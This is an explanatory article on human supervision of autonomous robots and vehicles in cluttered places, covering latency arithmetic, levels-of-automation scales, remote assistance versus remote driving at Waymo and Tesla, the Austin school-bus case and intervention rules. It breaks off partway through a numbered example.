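# Human Oversight of Autonomous Machines in Cluttered Physical Environments

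## What it means to supervise a machine that moves in a cluttered place

Human oversight of autonomous machines means watching, directing and sometimes overriding machines that act with some independence. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones act physically, so overseeing them raises problems that mostly don't arise when checking a computer's written output. These problems are worst in places that are crowded, changing or badly mapped.

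A wheeled robot is searching a partly collapsed office building for survivors. Its supervisor, the person whose job is to watch it and intervene when necessary, sits in a van two streets away with a joypad, a map and the feed from one camera. She clicks on a spot at the far end of a corridor, and the robot drives there by itself, steering round the rubble its sensors detect. Halfway along, dust obscures the camera's view. The map shows a clear floor, but it dates from before the last aftershock. The robot is still driving towards something pale lying across its path, which could be a strip of plasterboard or an arm.

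The supervisor can let the machine run, stop it, draw a new route or drive it with the joypad. The last three are interventions, which are a person's acts that change what a running machine would otherwise do. Whether an intervention takes effect depends on who or what has authority, the power to decide what the machine does next. If the collision-avoidance software can block the supervisor's joypad command, the software has some of that authority.

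The corridor is invented, but people have worked in places much like it. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) describe the robots that searched under the rubble of the World Trade Center in 2001. Their operators were exhausted and short of sleep, got little sensor information because of dust and poor light, and made mistakes. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, plant workers drove robots after brief training, often for many hours in protective suits and sometimes with radiation alarms going off.

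### What makes a place cluttered

A cluttered environment contains many objects, people or changes that the machine's designers could not list in advance. A hospital corridor with three visitors and a trolley is cluttered in this sense. A warehouse rack with ten thousand parts in recorded positions is full but not cluttered, because it is quite predictable.

Objects in a cluttered place hide one another, so a clear camera picture can still miss something important. People change course in response to the machine, which makes their paths harder to predict than those of falling bricks. Maps become outdated, sometimes within minutes. A robot has to touch things to push a door open or lift a beam, but the same push against a person or a prop that holds up the ceiling does harm. A rule against all contact would prevent such accidents, but it would also prevent most of the useful work.

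Conditions like these help explain why people controlled rescue robots by hand for so long. Chiou and colleagues, writing when most disaster-response robots still had little or no autonomy, give two reasons besides the disorder of the sites. The work requires people to make judgements, such as whether a victim is alive, from incomplete information. The industries concerned are also conservative. The Fukushima robots had several autonomous functions, but the people in charge distrusted these functions and had operators control every movement by hand.

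### What physical action adds to oversight

The supervisor in the van has only seconds, and some of that time passes before she sees anything. By contrast, a clerk who checks a computer's decisions on loan applications can spend an afternoon checking and can reverse a bad decision the following week.

Latency is the delay between an event at the machine and its display to a remote person, or between that person's command and the machine's response. Both delays add to her own reaction time, and the robot keeps moving throughout:

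distance travelled before the machine responds = speed × (display delay + reaction time + command delay)

Suppose the picture arrives 0.3 seconds late, she needs one second to notice the shape and press stop, and the command takes 0.2 seconds to arrive. Before it begins to brake, a robot moving at one metre per second travels 1.5 metres, and a vehicle moving at ten metres per second travels 15. If the arm is one metre ahead, either machine will reach it before her command arrives, however attentive and skilled she is.

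Some physical acts also cannot be undone. In *The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Lin, Unni Krishnan and Li (2023) had people supervise a remote robot arm as it sorted objects into boxes. Participants could correct a wrong grasp or placement only before confirming it. This limit was a rule of the laboratory task, but in a damaged building gravity makes such errors permanent, and a supervisor who reviews the act afterwards can only record what went wrong.

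Situation awareness means knowing what is around the machine, what it means and what will happen next. In the corridor she can see a pale shape, but she can hardly tell whether it is a board or an arm, and she can only guess what will happen next. The remote link itself reduces her awareness considerably. The MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan notes in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that people working from video, without peripheral vision or good depth perception, easily lose track of where a remote robot arm is and how fast it is moving. People also lose situation awareness for other reasons, such as boredom, even when the picture is perfect.

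### Four arrangements that look alike from outside

A bystander who sees the robot roll past cannot tell whether a person or a computer is steering it. The difference is which of them runs the control loop, the cycle of sensing, comparing and adjusting that repeats many times a second to keep the machine on course.

In teleoperation, a person directly commands the machine's motion from a distance. She closes the control loop with her eyes and hands, so control lapses if she looks away. In supervisory control, she sets goals and monitors the machine while it closes the loop itself. The click on the far end of the corridor was a supervisory command.

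A few such commands can be enough to remove a nut from an underwater bolt. The person places the gripper on the nut once and stores a short program: grasp, turn half a circle, pull gently, measure the resistance. If the resistance is high, the nut is still on the thread, so the gripper releases, returns and repeats the turn. If it is low, the nut is free and the machine returns control to the person. She steers one half turn herself to record the movement, and the machine makes every turn after that. She still chooses the goal, the force limit and the test for whether the job is finished. *Supervised Autonomy* (Cheng and Zelinsky, 2001) applied the same division to a mobile robot. The robot handled basic perception and action, while the person had a set of qualitative instructions, a simple screen and feedback.

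Remote assistance is easy to mistake for either of these. A distant person gives the machine information or advice, such as "that is plasterboard, you can go over it," but does not drive it. The machine closes its own control loop, as it does under supervisory control. But a remote assistant may have no duty to watch between requests, and may know nothing about the robot until a request arrives, so the robot may go unmonitored unless someone else has that job.

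In unsupervised operation, nobody has that duty, as with a robot vacuum cleaner in an empty flat. This is formally very different from supervisory control, but a supervisor who has stopped looking gives a person lying in the corridor little more protection than having no supervisor.

The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe the supervisor's position. Merat (2019) sets out definitions for driving, developed by working groups of researchers and industry in Europe, North America and Japan. The definitions depend on whether the driver physically controls the vehicle and how much the driver monitors the situation. Roughly, a person in the loop is steering and watching, a person on the loop watches while the machine steers, and a person out of the loop is no longer following events. Writers on military and decision software often use the phrases to describe permission instead, so that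 a person in the loop must approve an act before it happens and a person on the loop can only veto it. The driving definitions are more useful for moving machines because they include watching, without which a person can make little use of a veto.

The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the spread of jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do. Four decades later, that is still a fair description of being on the loop, watching a robot that rarely needs help.

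### From the seabed to a ten-level scale

Supervisory control began as a way to work around communication delays. Sheridan traces remote handling to the 1940s, when engineers at Argonne National Laboratory built mechanical arms that let a person outside a sealed cell handle radioactive material inside it. Electrical links and closed-circuit television soon let people operate the arms from any distance. By 1965 laboratory experiments had shown the problems that delay causes, and the Surveyor lunar craft then demonstrated them on a real mission. An operator who gets late feedback has to make a small move, wait to see the result, and move again. If the machine can sense and correct its own movements, the operator avoids most of that waiting. Sheridan adds that the method also helped where there was no delay, because avoiding a collision or keeping hold of an object can require faster reactions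 than a remote operator has.

People controlling machines on the sea floor faced a similar problem, in murky water. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people could control underwater vehicles, arms and sensors for search, recovery and manipulation at different degrees of automation. According to *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), Sheridan and Verplank thought full autonomy was out of reach for such demanding work with the devices of the day. They proposed supervisory control and intermediate levels of automation, which would bring some of the benefit without full autonomy. Their ten-level scale became famous in a condensed form, which is given below and illustrated with the corridor robot at a fork.

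| Level | What the computer does | At a fork in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person takes every decision and action | She chooses a branch and drives |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The screen lists every passable branch |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen lists the two widest |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen proposes the left branch |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | The robot turns left after she clicks "yes" |
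| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The robot turns left in five seconds unless she clicks "no" |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The robot turns left and a message follows |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The robot turns left; she finds out if she asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the software so determines | The robot turns left; a message may or may not follow |
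| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | The robot turns left whatever she does |

If the supervisor is distracted, the robot waits at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6, so the step between these levels is larger than it looks. From level 7 to level 9, the robot behaves identically at the fork, and only the supervisor's knowledge of its behaviour changes.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, addressed the scale's failure to account for machines that do several kinds of work at once. Their model sets a separate level for each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. The corridor robot might gather sensor data and steer at a high level of automation, while the supervisor does nearly all the analysis of pale shapes and approves each change of route. This profile is far more informative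 than "level 6", and it shows where problems could arise. For example, a supervisor who has kept the decision but handed over the gathering of information depends on whatever the sensors happened to collect. The paper also warned that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it.

### Why one number is not enough

Johnson and colleagues object that even the richer scheme leaves out how person and machine depend on each other. They question whether level 3 is really a low level of autonomy if the software filters the options and the supervisor cannot see what it dropped. They also point out that "autonomy" covers both self-sufficiency, the ability to do the job without help, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A single number can't describe a robot that could do the whole search by itself but moves only on command, because that robot is highly self-sufficient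 but has almost no self-directedness.

Their strongest example is one of the middle levels, which in its original wording has the computer inform the person in plenty of time to stop it. Yet the accompanying list of human and computer functions doesn't include stopping. The scheme lays out requests, choices and approvals as a sequence, but a supervisor who might have to stop a robot must watch it while it acts, and in a cluttered place that watching is most of the job.

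The Defense Science Board, an advisory committee to the United States Department of Defense, was blunter in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). Its task force reviewed many department-funded studies of levels of autonomy and found them "not particularly helpful" for design. It said the levels focused attention on the computer rather than its collaboration with the person, and wrongly implied that a vehicle could stay at one level throughout a mission. The board wanted designers to allocate each function explicitly and expect the allocation to vary with the phase of the mission. The scales also disagreed with one another, as a commentary in the defence publication War on the Rocks observed.

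A robot can change its level of autonomy within a minute, and there is evidence that it should. Chiou and colleagues let operators switch a robot between joypad driving and autonomous navigation in the middle of a task. In navigation tests with a real robot, the switchable system outperformed systems fixed in a single mode. In simulation, performance improved further when the software could also start a switch. On a physical robot, though, this sometimes led to conflict between the operator and the software over control. The label "semi-autonomous" covers all of these cases without distinguishing between them.

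The scales still have some value. Johnson and colleagues note that the original table was presented as describing only "a single elemental decisive step", and that Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken it. The level of autonomy does seem to matter for one step under fixed conditions. When Lin and colleagues gave 13 people a reliable robot arm, the most autonomous version produced the best performance and the lowest workload, but also the lowest engagement. Researchers had hoped that intermediate levels would avoid this kind of effect, and *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) discusses them as a way to keep operators involved. But the sorting task had only three objects, in positions known beforehand, and was far simpler than working in a collapsed building. Jamieson and Skraaning, who argue for research on the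 problems of real operating environments, accept that models of types and levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

So a level can reasonably describe one function at one moment, but it doesn't adequately describe an arrangement for oversight. Before the robot enters the building, the supervisor in the van also needs to know who decides whether the shape is plasterboard, and whose command prevails if the software disagrees. She needs to know whether to step in at the first dust or only when the robot sends a request. She also needs to know how to step in, because stopping the robot, giving it a new route and grabbing the joypad have different effects on a robot that may be resting on loose rubble. The arrangement should also settle whether she could notice the shape with five other robots on her screen, and who is accountable if it turns out to be an arm.

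## Advice, approval and direct control

Suppose a supervisor in a van tells a robot that a pale shape is plasterboard and it can drive over it, but the robot's software classifies the shape as a person. Whichever of them decides whether the robot moves has the authority. Authority differs from ability, which is being in a position to get the decision right, and from responsibility, which is having to answer for the outcome. If there is dust on the camera lens, the supervisor may have full authority but almost no ability, and her employer may be responsible for a decision it had no chance to make.

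During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), city dispatchers telephoned Waymo 31 times to get vehicles moved, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. The dispatchers presumably knew which cars were in the way, but they could only ask Waymo to move them and had no direct control over them. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally.

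### Who acts when nobody answers

A person can advise a machine, approve its actions in advance, veto them, or control it directly. The quickest way to tell these arrangements apart is by what happens when the person says nothing, which is common because people are busy and communication links drop.

| The person | Who acts by default | If the person is silent | If the person is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
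| Advises | The machine | It carries on, waits or stops, depending on its design | It acts on the bad advice unless its software rejects it |
| Must approve | Nobody, until the person agrees | The machine waits | A wrong "yes" releases a harmful act; a wrong "no" blocks a useful one |
| May veto | The machine | It goes ahead | A missed veto lets a harmful act through; a needless veto costs time |
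| Drives | The person | A good design stops the machine; a crude one repeats the last command | The error goes straight to the wheels or the arm, unless software blocks it |

Approval and veto are levels 5 and 6 on the ten-level scale of Sheridan and Verplank. The scale has no level for a person advising the machine, because the computer makes the suggestions and the person chooses among them.

The right choice depends mostly on what could happen if the supervisor doesn't respond. The rescue robot should need approval before it pushes a beam aside, since waiting takes a minute and a wrong push could bring down the ceiling. When the same robot picks between two clear corridors, a veto is enough. If every action needs approval, a supervisor who clicks "yes" two hundred times a day will probably stop reading the requests, which makes the approvals less useful as a safeguard. The arrangement,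 like the level of automation, is therefore best chosen separately for each action.

Advice can be hard to distinguish from approval. If a robot can't move until someone replies, its adviser is approving its movements, even if her job is described as advisory. She may not know this, because a question like "Is that plasterboard?" seems to be only about building materials, though answering "yes" may set a heavy machine moving. An easy fix is to show on the screen what the machine will do after each possible answer.

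### What the rules call a remote driver

SAE International, the engineering body behind the standard terms for automated driving, mainly distinguishes between remote assistance and remote driving. It defines remote assistance as above, but only for vehicles in driverless operation. In remote driving, a distant person does some or all of the driving in real time. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, applies the definition of remote assistance to Waymo's staff in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

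California's regulations, in the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, turn these activities into two kinds of people. (The DMV is the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.)

- A remote driver is someone outside the driver's seat who performs part or all of the "dynamic driving task" in real time, or who takes over when the system fails. The definition mentions braking, steering, acceleration and changing gear.
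- A remote assistant gives information or advice so that a trip can continue when the vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage, or alerts the vehicle that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition. The assistant can also give the vehicle new goals or tasks, but does not drive it.

The minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The dynamic driving task covers steering, speed, planning manoeuvres, signalling and watching the road. It excludes strategic choices such as the destination and waypoints, so an assistant can change those without becoming a driver.

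The regulations, however, count recognising and classifying objects as part of the driving task, so an assistant who tells a car in traffic whether a bus has its lights flashing is doing some of that task, more or less in real time. A strict reading could make her a remote driver while she answers. The regulators almost certainly don't intend this, since all their examples of remote driving involve the vehicle's controls. But a one-word answer can make a car move as surely as pressing a pedal can, and a distinction based on the controls largely leaves out that kind of influence.

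California's assistants can also do more than advise. The California State Assembly paper notes that they must be able to immobilise the vehicle and bring it to a controlled stop. In principle this gives them something like a veto, but they can use it only if they are watching at the time.

### Waymo's agents

Waymo explains in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote assistance agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle. The vehicle sends a specific request for information, an agent replies, and the driving software uses or rejects the reply. Waymo rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from beginning to end. About 70 agents are on duty for some 3,000 vehicles, so they could not watch every vehicle constantly.

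So these agents are remote assistants, not supervisors. If the software doesn't detect that it needs help, it sends no request and the agent's judgement is never used.

"Advice" also covers more than answering questions. In January 2026 a Waymo vehicle hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later gave the vehicle directions to move to the curb. The software still steered, so this was assistance under both definitions, but telling a car where to go is closer to an instruction than to an opinion. Waymo keeps a separate team in the United States for more complex work, such as dealing with emergency services and the aftermath of collisions.

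### Tesla's remote drivers

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox about the remote staff who support their driverless vehicles. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on their answers, says nearly all the companies made clear that their staff do not drive remotely. But Tesla told Markey in its letter, as Futurism reports, that its operators in Austin and Palo Alto may take direct control as the "final escalation maneuver", after every other intervention has failed, and only at up to ten miles per hour. Tesla allows this so that it can quickly move a vehicle stuck in a bad position.

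The speed limit of 10 miles per hour, or about 4.5 metres per second, provides most of the safety here. If the picture takes 0.15 seconds to arrive, the operator needs one second to react, and the command takes another 0.15 seconds to reach the car, the car travels 5.8 metres before it begins to brake. At 30 miles per hour it would travel more than 17 metres. Halving both network delays at the lower speed saves only about 70 centimetres, because the operator's reaction accounts for most of the delay.

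Those delays are borrowed from Waymo's American operations, since Tesla gave the senator no figures. The others were more forthcoming, up to a point.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Waymo | 150 milliseconds to agents in the US, 250 to agents abroad | No figure in the report |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | No figure in the report |
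| Motional | 300 milliseconds from vehicle to agent, 80 in return | No figure in the report |
| Zoox | No figure in the report | 333 milliseconds |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not provided | Not provided |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds of delay can already make remote driving dangerous, and complains that each company has in effect set its own safety threshold. This complaint is serious for remote driving but weaker for advice. A person walking across the road covers about 35 centimetres in a quarter of a second, while an agent probably needs several seconds to read a question, look at the video and answer. The video can be out of date by the time the agent answers, but network delay is a small part of the reason. The office acknowledges that no research has established what delay makes remote assistance dangerous.

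Several companies also told the office that their vehicles are often designed to reach a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over, if they can't communicate with an assistant in time. The office replies that this shows how much the vehicles depend on assistants, and that the companies are assuming a vehicle can get off the road without one. The second point seems right, since a car that needs help because it is boxed in may be unable to pull over for the same reason.

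Two Tesla robotaxis have crashed while remote operators were driving them, one in July 2025 and the other in January 2026. Tesla won't say how many times its operators have taken over, so the crashes can't show whether remote driving is more dangerous than leaving the car where it is, but they do show that handing control to a person doesn't make the manoeuvre safe. Tesla calls on its operators only after everything else has failed, so they have to move cars out of awkward positions using cameras. The speed limit reduces the force of a collision without making a mistake less likely.

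### Remote operators in the home

Home robots use direct control far more freely. NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid robot from the American-Norwegian company 1X, is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and costs $20,000, or $499 a month. In October 2026 it was still on pre-order, with American deliveries promised for that year, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. For its first owners, NEO will do basic chores by itself, and they can book a session with a 1X employee for anything it hasn't learned.

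SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report on the robot, describes how that employee controls the robot's movements from the United States, wearing a virtual-reality headset and seeing the home through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head. The owner has to schedule the session and then let the employee in, by voice or by phone. Rings of light at the robot's ears change colour while a person is in control, which guards against one kind of mode confusion, a false belief about who is in control. Owners can also drive the robot themselves with a headset.

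In the home, the owner decides whether and when anyone may take control of the robot, the operator decides how its hands move, and the software enforces limits the owner has set in advance, such as rooms the robot may not enter. Ynetnews' *NEO* describes these limits as applying to remote control, whereas SMARTmania says the robot won't enter a forbidden room at all, even to clean it. Buyers would do well to find out which is true, since only the stricter version restrains the robot when it is working alone.

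In this arrangement, an owner's failure to open a session does little harm. The laundry stays unfolded, but no traffic is held up. Mistakes can do more harm. In an early press trial that SMARTmania describes, a remote operator took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge, and the robot nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* recounts a day that the *Wall Street Journal* spent testing NEO in October 2025, during which the robot completed no task on its own.

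It is hard to say how much operators will have to do once robots reach ordinary homes. OODA Loop's *1x neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* notes that 1X had not specified which functions would work without a person. Results from Figure, another maker of humanoid robots, give a rough guide. In September 2026 it reported that its robots finished 56% of trials of tidying, towel-folding and bed-making in 30 homes they had not trained in, compared with 9% for a model trained without its data on human behaviour. At the higher rate, 44% of attempts would still leave something for a person to finish.

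1X also wants the sessions as training data, so that NEO needs less help with the same job next time. That gives the company a reason to have people drive the robot even where a few words of advice might be enough. Market Business News calls the sessions "remote expert supervision", which sounds like someone is watching the robot, when the person is moving its arms.

### Can a machine reject bad advice?

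Driverless car companies typically answer worries about their remote staff by saying that bad advice can't do much harm because the vehicle will reject it. All seven companies gave Markey's office some version of this answer. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality", even if the remote assistant had out-of-date pictures. Waymo wrote that its driving system can reject suggestions if it "deems it appropriate".

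The argument holds only if the software can detect bad advice, follows its own evidence when that evidence is stronger than the advice, and has good independent evidence at the very moment it requests help.

All three can hold for physical obstacles, so the companies' claim is quite plausible there. If an agent tells a car to use a lane with a lorry in it, the car's sensors detect the lorry whether or not the agent has noticed it. The car may have requested help with something else, such as whether a police officer was waving it through, and its uncertainty about the officer doesn't weaken its evidence about the lorry.

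It is much less plausible when the advice concerns the very thing the car was unsure of. Take a car whose software puts the chance that a school bus has its stop signals on at 50%, and suppose agents get this question wrong one time in twenty, whichever the true answer is. (All these numbers are invented.) If the agent says "no", Bayes' rule gives:

chance that the signals are on = (0.5 × 0.05) ÷ (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 5%

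The answer has outweighed the car's own evidence, as it should if agents are usually right. If the software had started at 99%, the same "no" would have lowered it to about 84%, and the car would have good reason to stay put. But software that starts at 99% has little reason to ask, so the car's own evidence gives the least protection against a wrong answer when the car most needs help.

If one agent tells a car that no children are boarding a bus, there may still be a 5% chance that they are. If driving past boarding children is 100 times worse than waiting needlessly, the car should move only when that chance is below about 1%. A second "no" from another agent would lower it to roughly 0.3% if the two make mistakes independently, but they may not if both rely on the same poor picture. The car could also wait for the bus to leave. A machine therefore doesn't need better evidence than its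 adviser to be safe from a wrong answer, but it does need a rule that a single answer can't permit a dangerous action.

### The school bus in Austin

A case from Austin, Texas, tests the claim. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. It was daylight, and the weather was clear. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

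According to the NTSB's account, which is based on video, three cars passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, but nobody crashed.

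The vehicle did not reject the wrong answer, so the assurance failed at least once, though it's harder to say which part failed. The car had stopped before anyone advised it to, which suggests that its software had some evidence that the bus mattered. Perhaps that evidence was too weak to set against the agent's reply, in which case the car needs better perception. Or the evidence may have been strong enough and the software gave the reply too much weight, in which case it needs a stricter rule about what a "no" allows the car to do.

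The question was also poor because it combined two others, whether this was a school bus and whether its signals were on, and "no" is a correct answer if either is false. An agent who thought the lights were off would have pressed the same button as one who mistook the bus for some other vehicle. Two separate questions would at least have shown the software, and later the investigators, where the mistake was.

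In its preliminary account, the NTSB doesn't explain why the agent said "no", what the agent could see or how long the reply took. It also doesn't establish whether the car would have moved without a reply, which determines whether the agent was advising or approving. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) says the passing cars prompted the request for help, but the NTSB reports only the order of events. School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), gives a cause that the board had not determined.

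Markey's office raised two other possible explanations, a slow connection and an agent without an American driving licence. Neither looks likely here, because the agent was in Michigan and both concerns apply mainly to Waymo's staff abroad.

Blaming the agent alone would also overlook earlier violations caused by the software. Waymo explained them in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator. Waymo had programmed its vehicles not to hold up priority vehicles such as buses. After a software release in August 2025, some cars stopped for a school bus, wrongly calculated that they were in its way, and set off again. Waymo attributes 12 citations to this behaviour and had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November, eight weeks before the case on East Oltorf Street. The same illegal act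 can therefore come from a person's wrong answer or from the software alone, so removing the agent would not necessarily have kept the car still.

Later events haven't settled the matter. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the NTSB began looking into another Austin case, from 25 March. By early September, the NTSB had given no probable cause for the January case. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the software fix had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The query is also meant to find the causes of these later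 violations, but the announcement as reported there doesn't mention remote agents.

### How often people help

One wrong answer in Austin does not show how common wrong answers are. Estimating that would require knowing how many questions the vehicles send to staff, but all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their staff help. Tesla argued that the figure would reveal trade secrets. Futurism quotes a different explanation from Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, who said disclosure would show "how not-capable these systems really are".

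She may be right, but the number would be harder to interpret than either side suggests. A vehicle that rarely asks for help may be very capable, or it may be failing to detect when it needs help. The Waymo cars that set off again because of the August software release are an example of the second, since their software reached the wrong conclusion on its own. A company under pressure to report a low figure could also make its cars ask less often, which would be a bad outcome.

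The figure is still worth having because of the number of rides involved. Waymo says it provides over 400,000 a week. If one ride in ten led to a question, and agents answered wrongly only once in a thousand times, the fleet would receive 40 wrong answers every week. Whether that matters depends on how many of the 40 the software rejects, and no company gave the senator that number either. Companies could measure it without putting anyone at risk by feeding deliberately wrong answers to the driving software in simulation and counting how many it acts on.

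## When a supervisor should step in

Waymo's agents wait for a question, but the supervisor in the van has to decide for herself when to help. She will decide better with an intervention rule, which is a stated condition under which a person steps in or the machine asks for help. An example is "Take over if the robot hasn't moved for 20 seconds." "Keep an eye on it" is too vague to count, since two people could follow it faithfully and act a minute apart.

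That rule relies on the supervisor to notice the problem, so it fails when she looks away. She could instead have the robot ask for help, for instance by stopping and calling her whenever its sensors give a poor picture of the floor ahead. This frees her to do other work but, as with Waymo's cars, the robot won't call if its software misses the problem.

At a fixed checkpoint, the robot stops before any act on a list, such as pushing a beam, and waits for her approval. This doesn't depend on her attention or on the machine's assessment of itself. But designers have to write the list in advance, and in a cluttered place they will leave things out, such as a filing cabinet that happens to be holding up a wall. The rescue robot therefore needs a mixture: checkpoints for pushing and lifting, requests for help on unclear ground, and a watching supervisor for whatever nobody thought of.

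### When help is worth the risk

Stepping in has costs of its own. It interrupts the job, and the person may make things worse. A simple decision rule is to intervene when:

p × L > C + q × M

- p is the chance that the machine fails without help, and L is the cost of that failure.
- C is the cost of interrupting.
- q is the chance that the intervention itself does harm, and M is the cost of that harm.

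Suppose a failure and a botched intervention would each cause a loss of 1,000 units, and an interruption a loss of 5. If 1% of interventions are botched, the right-hand side is 5 + 10 = 15, so the supervisor should step in once the chance of failure passes 1.5%. If 5% are botched, the right-hand side is 5 + 50 = 55, and the threshold rises to 5.5%. The interruption hardly matters here, since doubling the loss from it would only raise the first threshold to 2%.

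These thresholds are low, so a supervisor who steps in whenever the chance of failure is 2% is right to do so, even though the robot would have managed without her 49 times out of 50. If her employer counts those 49 interventions as mistakes, she will learn to wait too long.

The rule assumes that the supervisor's help always works. If it prevents only half of the failures, stepping in has half the benefit and the same drawbacks, so the thresholds double to 3% and 11%. This matters most when she can see very little, because poor information makes her help less effective and more likely to do harm.

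A supervisor does not always step in when she should. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) models this by giving each attempt to override the machine a probability of taking effect, which represents how attentive and willing the person is. The attempt incurs a switching cost whether or not it takes effect, so overriding is worthwhile only if its advantage exceeds that cost divided by the probability. With a switching cost of 0.3, the advantage must exceed about 0.43 for someone who follows through 70% of the time, and 1.0 for someone who does so 30% of the time. A designer should therefore count on an inattentive supervisor to override only when the advantage is large.

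The paper tests the model on a simulated drone that had three seconds to descend to a set height. The most obvious policy, giving the human control whenever the drone's error passed a fixed limit, performed worst. Its total penalty was 55.3, compared with 45.6 for leaving the autopilot in charge throughout, 43.2 for leaving the human in charge and 40.5 for the model's own policy. The paper attributes this to unnecessary switching, but the fixed limit produced only 0.92 switches per run while the model's policy made 1.8, so the timing of the switches probably mattered more than their number. No people took part, and the "human" was a second controller with an invented attention profile that corrected errors faster but incurred a higher penalty. The result is a good reason to include a penalty for handovers in any rule, but it doesn't show how real operators behave.

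### Two seconds to stop a robot

An intervention can satisfy the inequality and still come too late. It also has to meet a time condition:

noticing + deciding + transmission + stopping ≤ time to harm

A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second towards a person standing three metres away will reach them in two seconds. The times below are illustrative, but none is especially pessimistic.

| Step | Time |
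|---|---|
| The picture reaches the supervisor | 0.15 seconds |
| She notices the person | 0.6 seconds |
| She decides to stop the robot | 0.5 seconds |
| The command reaches the robot | 0.15 seconds |
| The robot brakes to a standstill | 0.5 seconds |
| Total | 1.9 seconds |

The supervisor stops the robot with a tenth of a second to spare. The real margin is a little larger because the robot covers less ground as it slows down, and it stops about half a metre short.

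If she spends one second looking at another screen first, the robot hits the person before it starts to brake. The same happens if she is watching closely but the person walks towards the robot at one metre per second, because the gap then closes in 1.2 seconds and her command takes 1.4 seconds to arrive. In both cases she should intervene according to the inequality, but her command would arrive too late to prevent the collision. People often need much longer than this to take over from a machine they have stopped following, so the command could arrive even later.

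So a remote supervisor can't use a rule like "stop the robot if it is about to hit someone" at this speed. The robot's own sensors have to handle anything that close. Her rule needs an earlier trigger, such as a person entering the corridor. A checkpoint mostly avoids the problem, since the robot is already stopped and she can take a minute to look.

### How a machine decides to ask

The simplest method is an uncertainty threshold. The software gives each possible action a probability, and if the highest is below, say, 80%, the robot stops and requests help. This is easy to build, but it doesn't measure whether the robot needs help. If the robot could pass a pillar equally well on either side, the software may give each route 50%, and the robot will stop unnecessarily. It also won't stop if the software gives a bad route 99%.

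ThriftyDAgger, which Hoque and colleagues introduced in 2021 for robots that learn from human demonstrations, uses separate tests for novelty and risk to decide when to request a supervisor's help. For the novelty test, the designers train several versions of the robot's control software on different samples of the demonstrations. These versions tend to disagree more in unfamiliar situations, so wide disagreement triggers a request. For the risk test, another program estimates the chance of completing the task from the robot's current position. A low estimate triggers a request even if the situation is familiar, as when the robot is threading a cable through a narrow hole. The supervisor keeps control until the risk falls and the robot's proposed actions are close to the supervisor's own.

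The software sets the thresholds according to how often the supervisor can help. If she can help 10% of the time, roughly the most worrying tenth of situations trigger a request. This protects her time but doesn't account for how serious a failure would be. On a bad day, far more than a tenth of situations could pass the 1.5% threshold.

KnowNo, from Ren and colleagues in 2023, was designed for robots that use a language model to plan. It applies a statistical method called conformal prediction, which turns a model's unreliable probabilities into a threshold with a known error rate. With invented numbers, it works like this:

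1. The designers collect 99 example situations and record the right next action for each. The language model gives a probability to every action on a short list.
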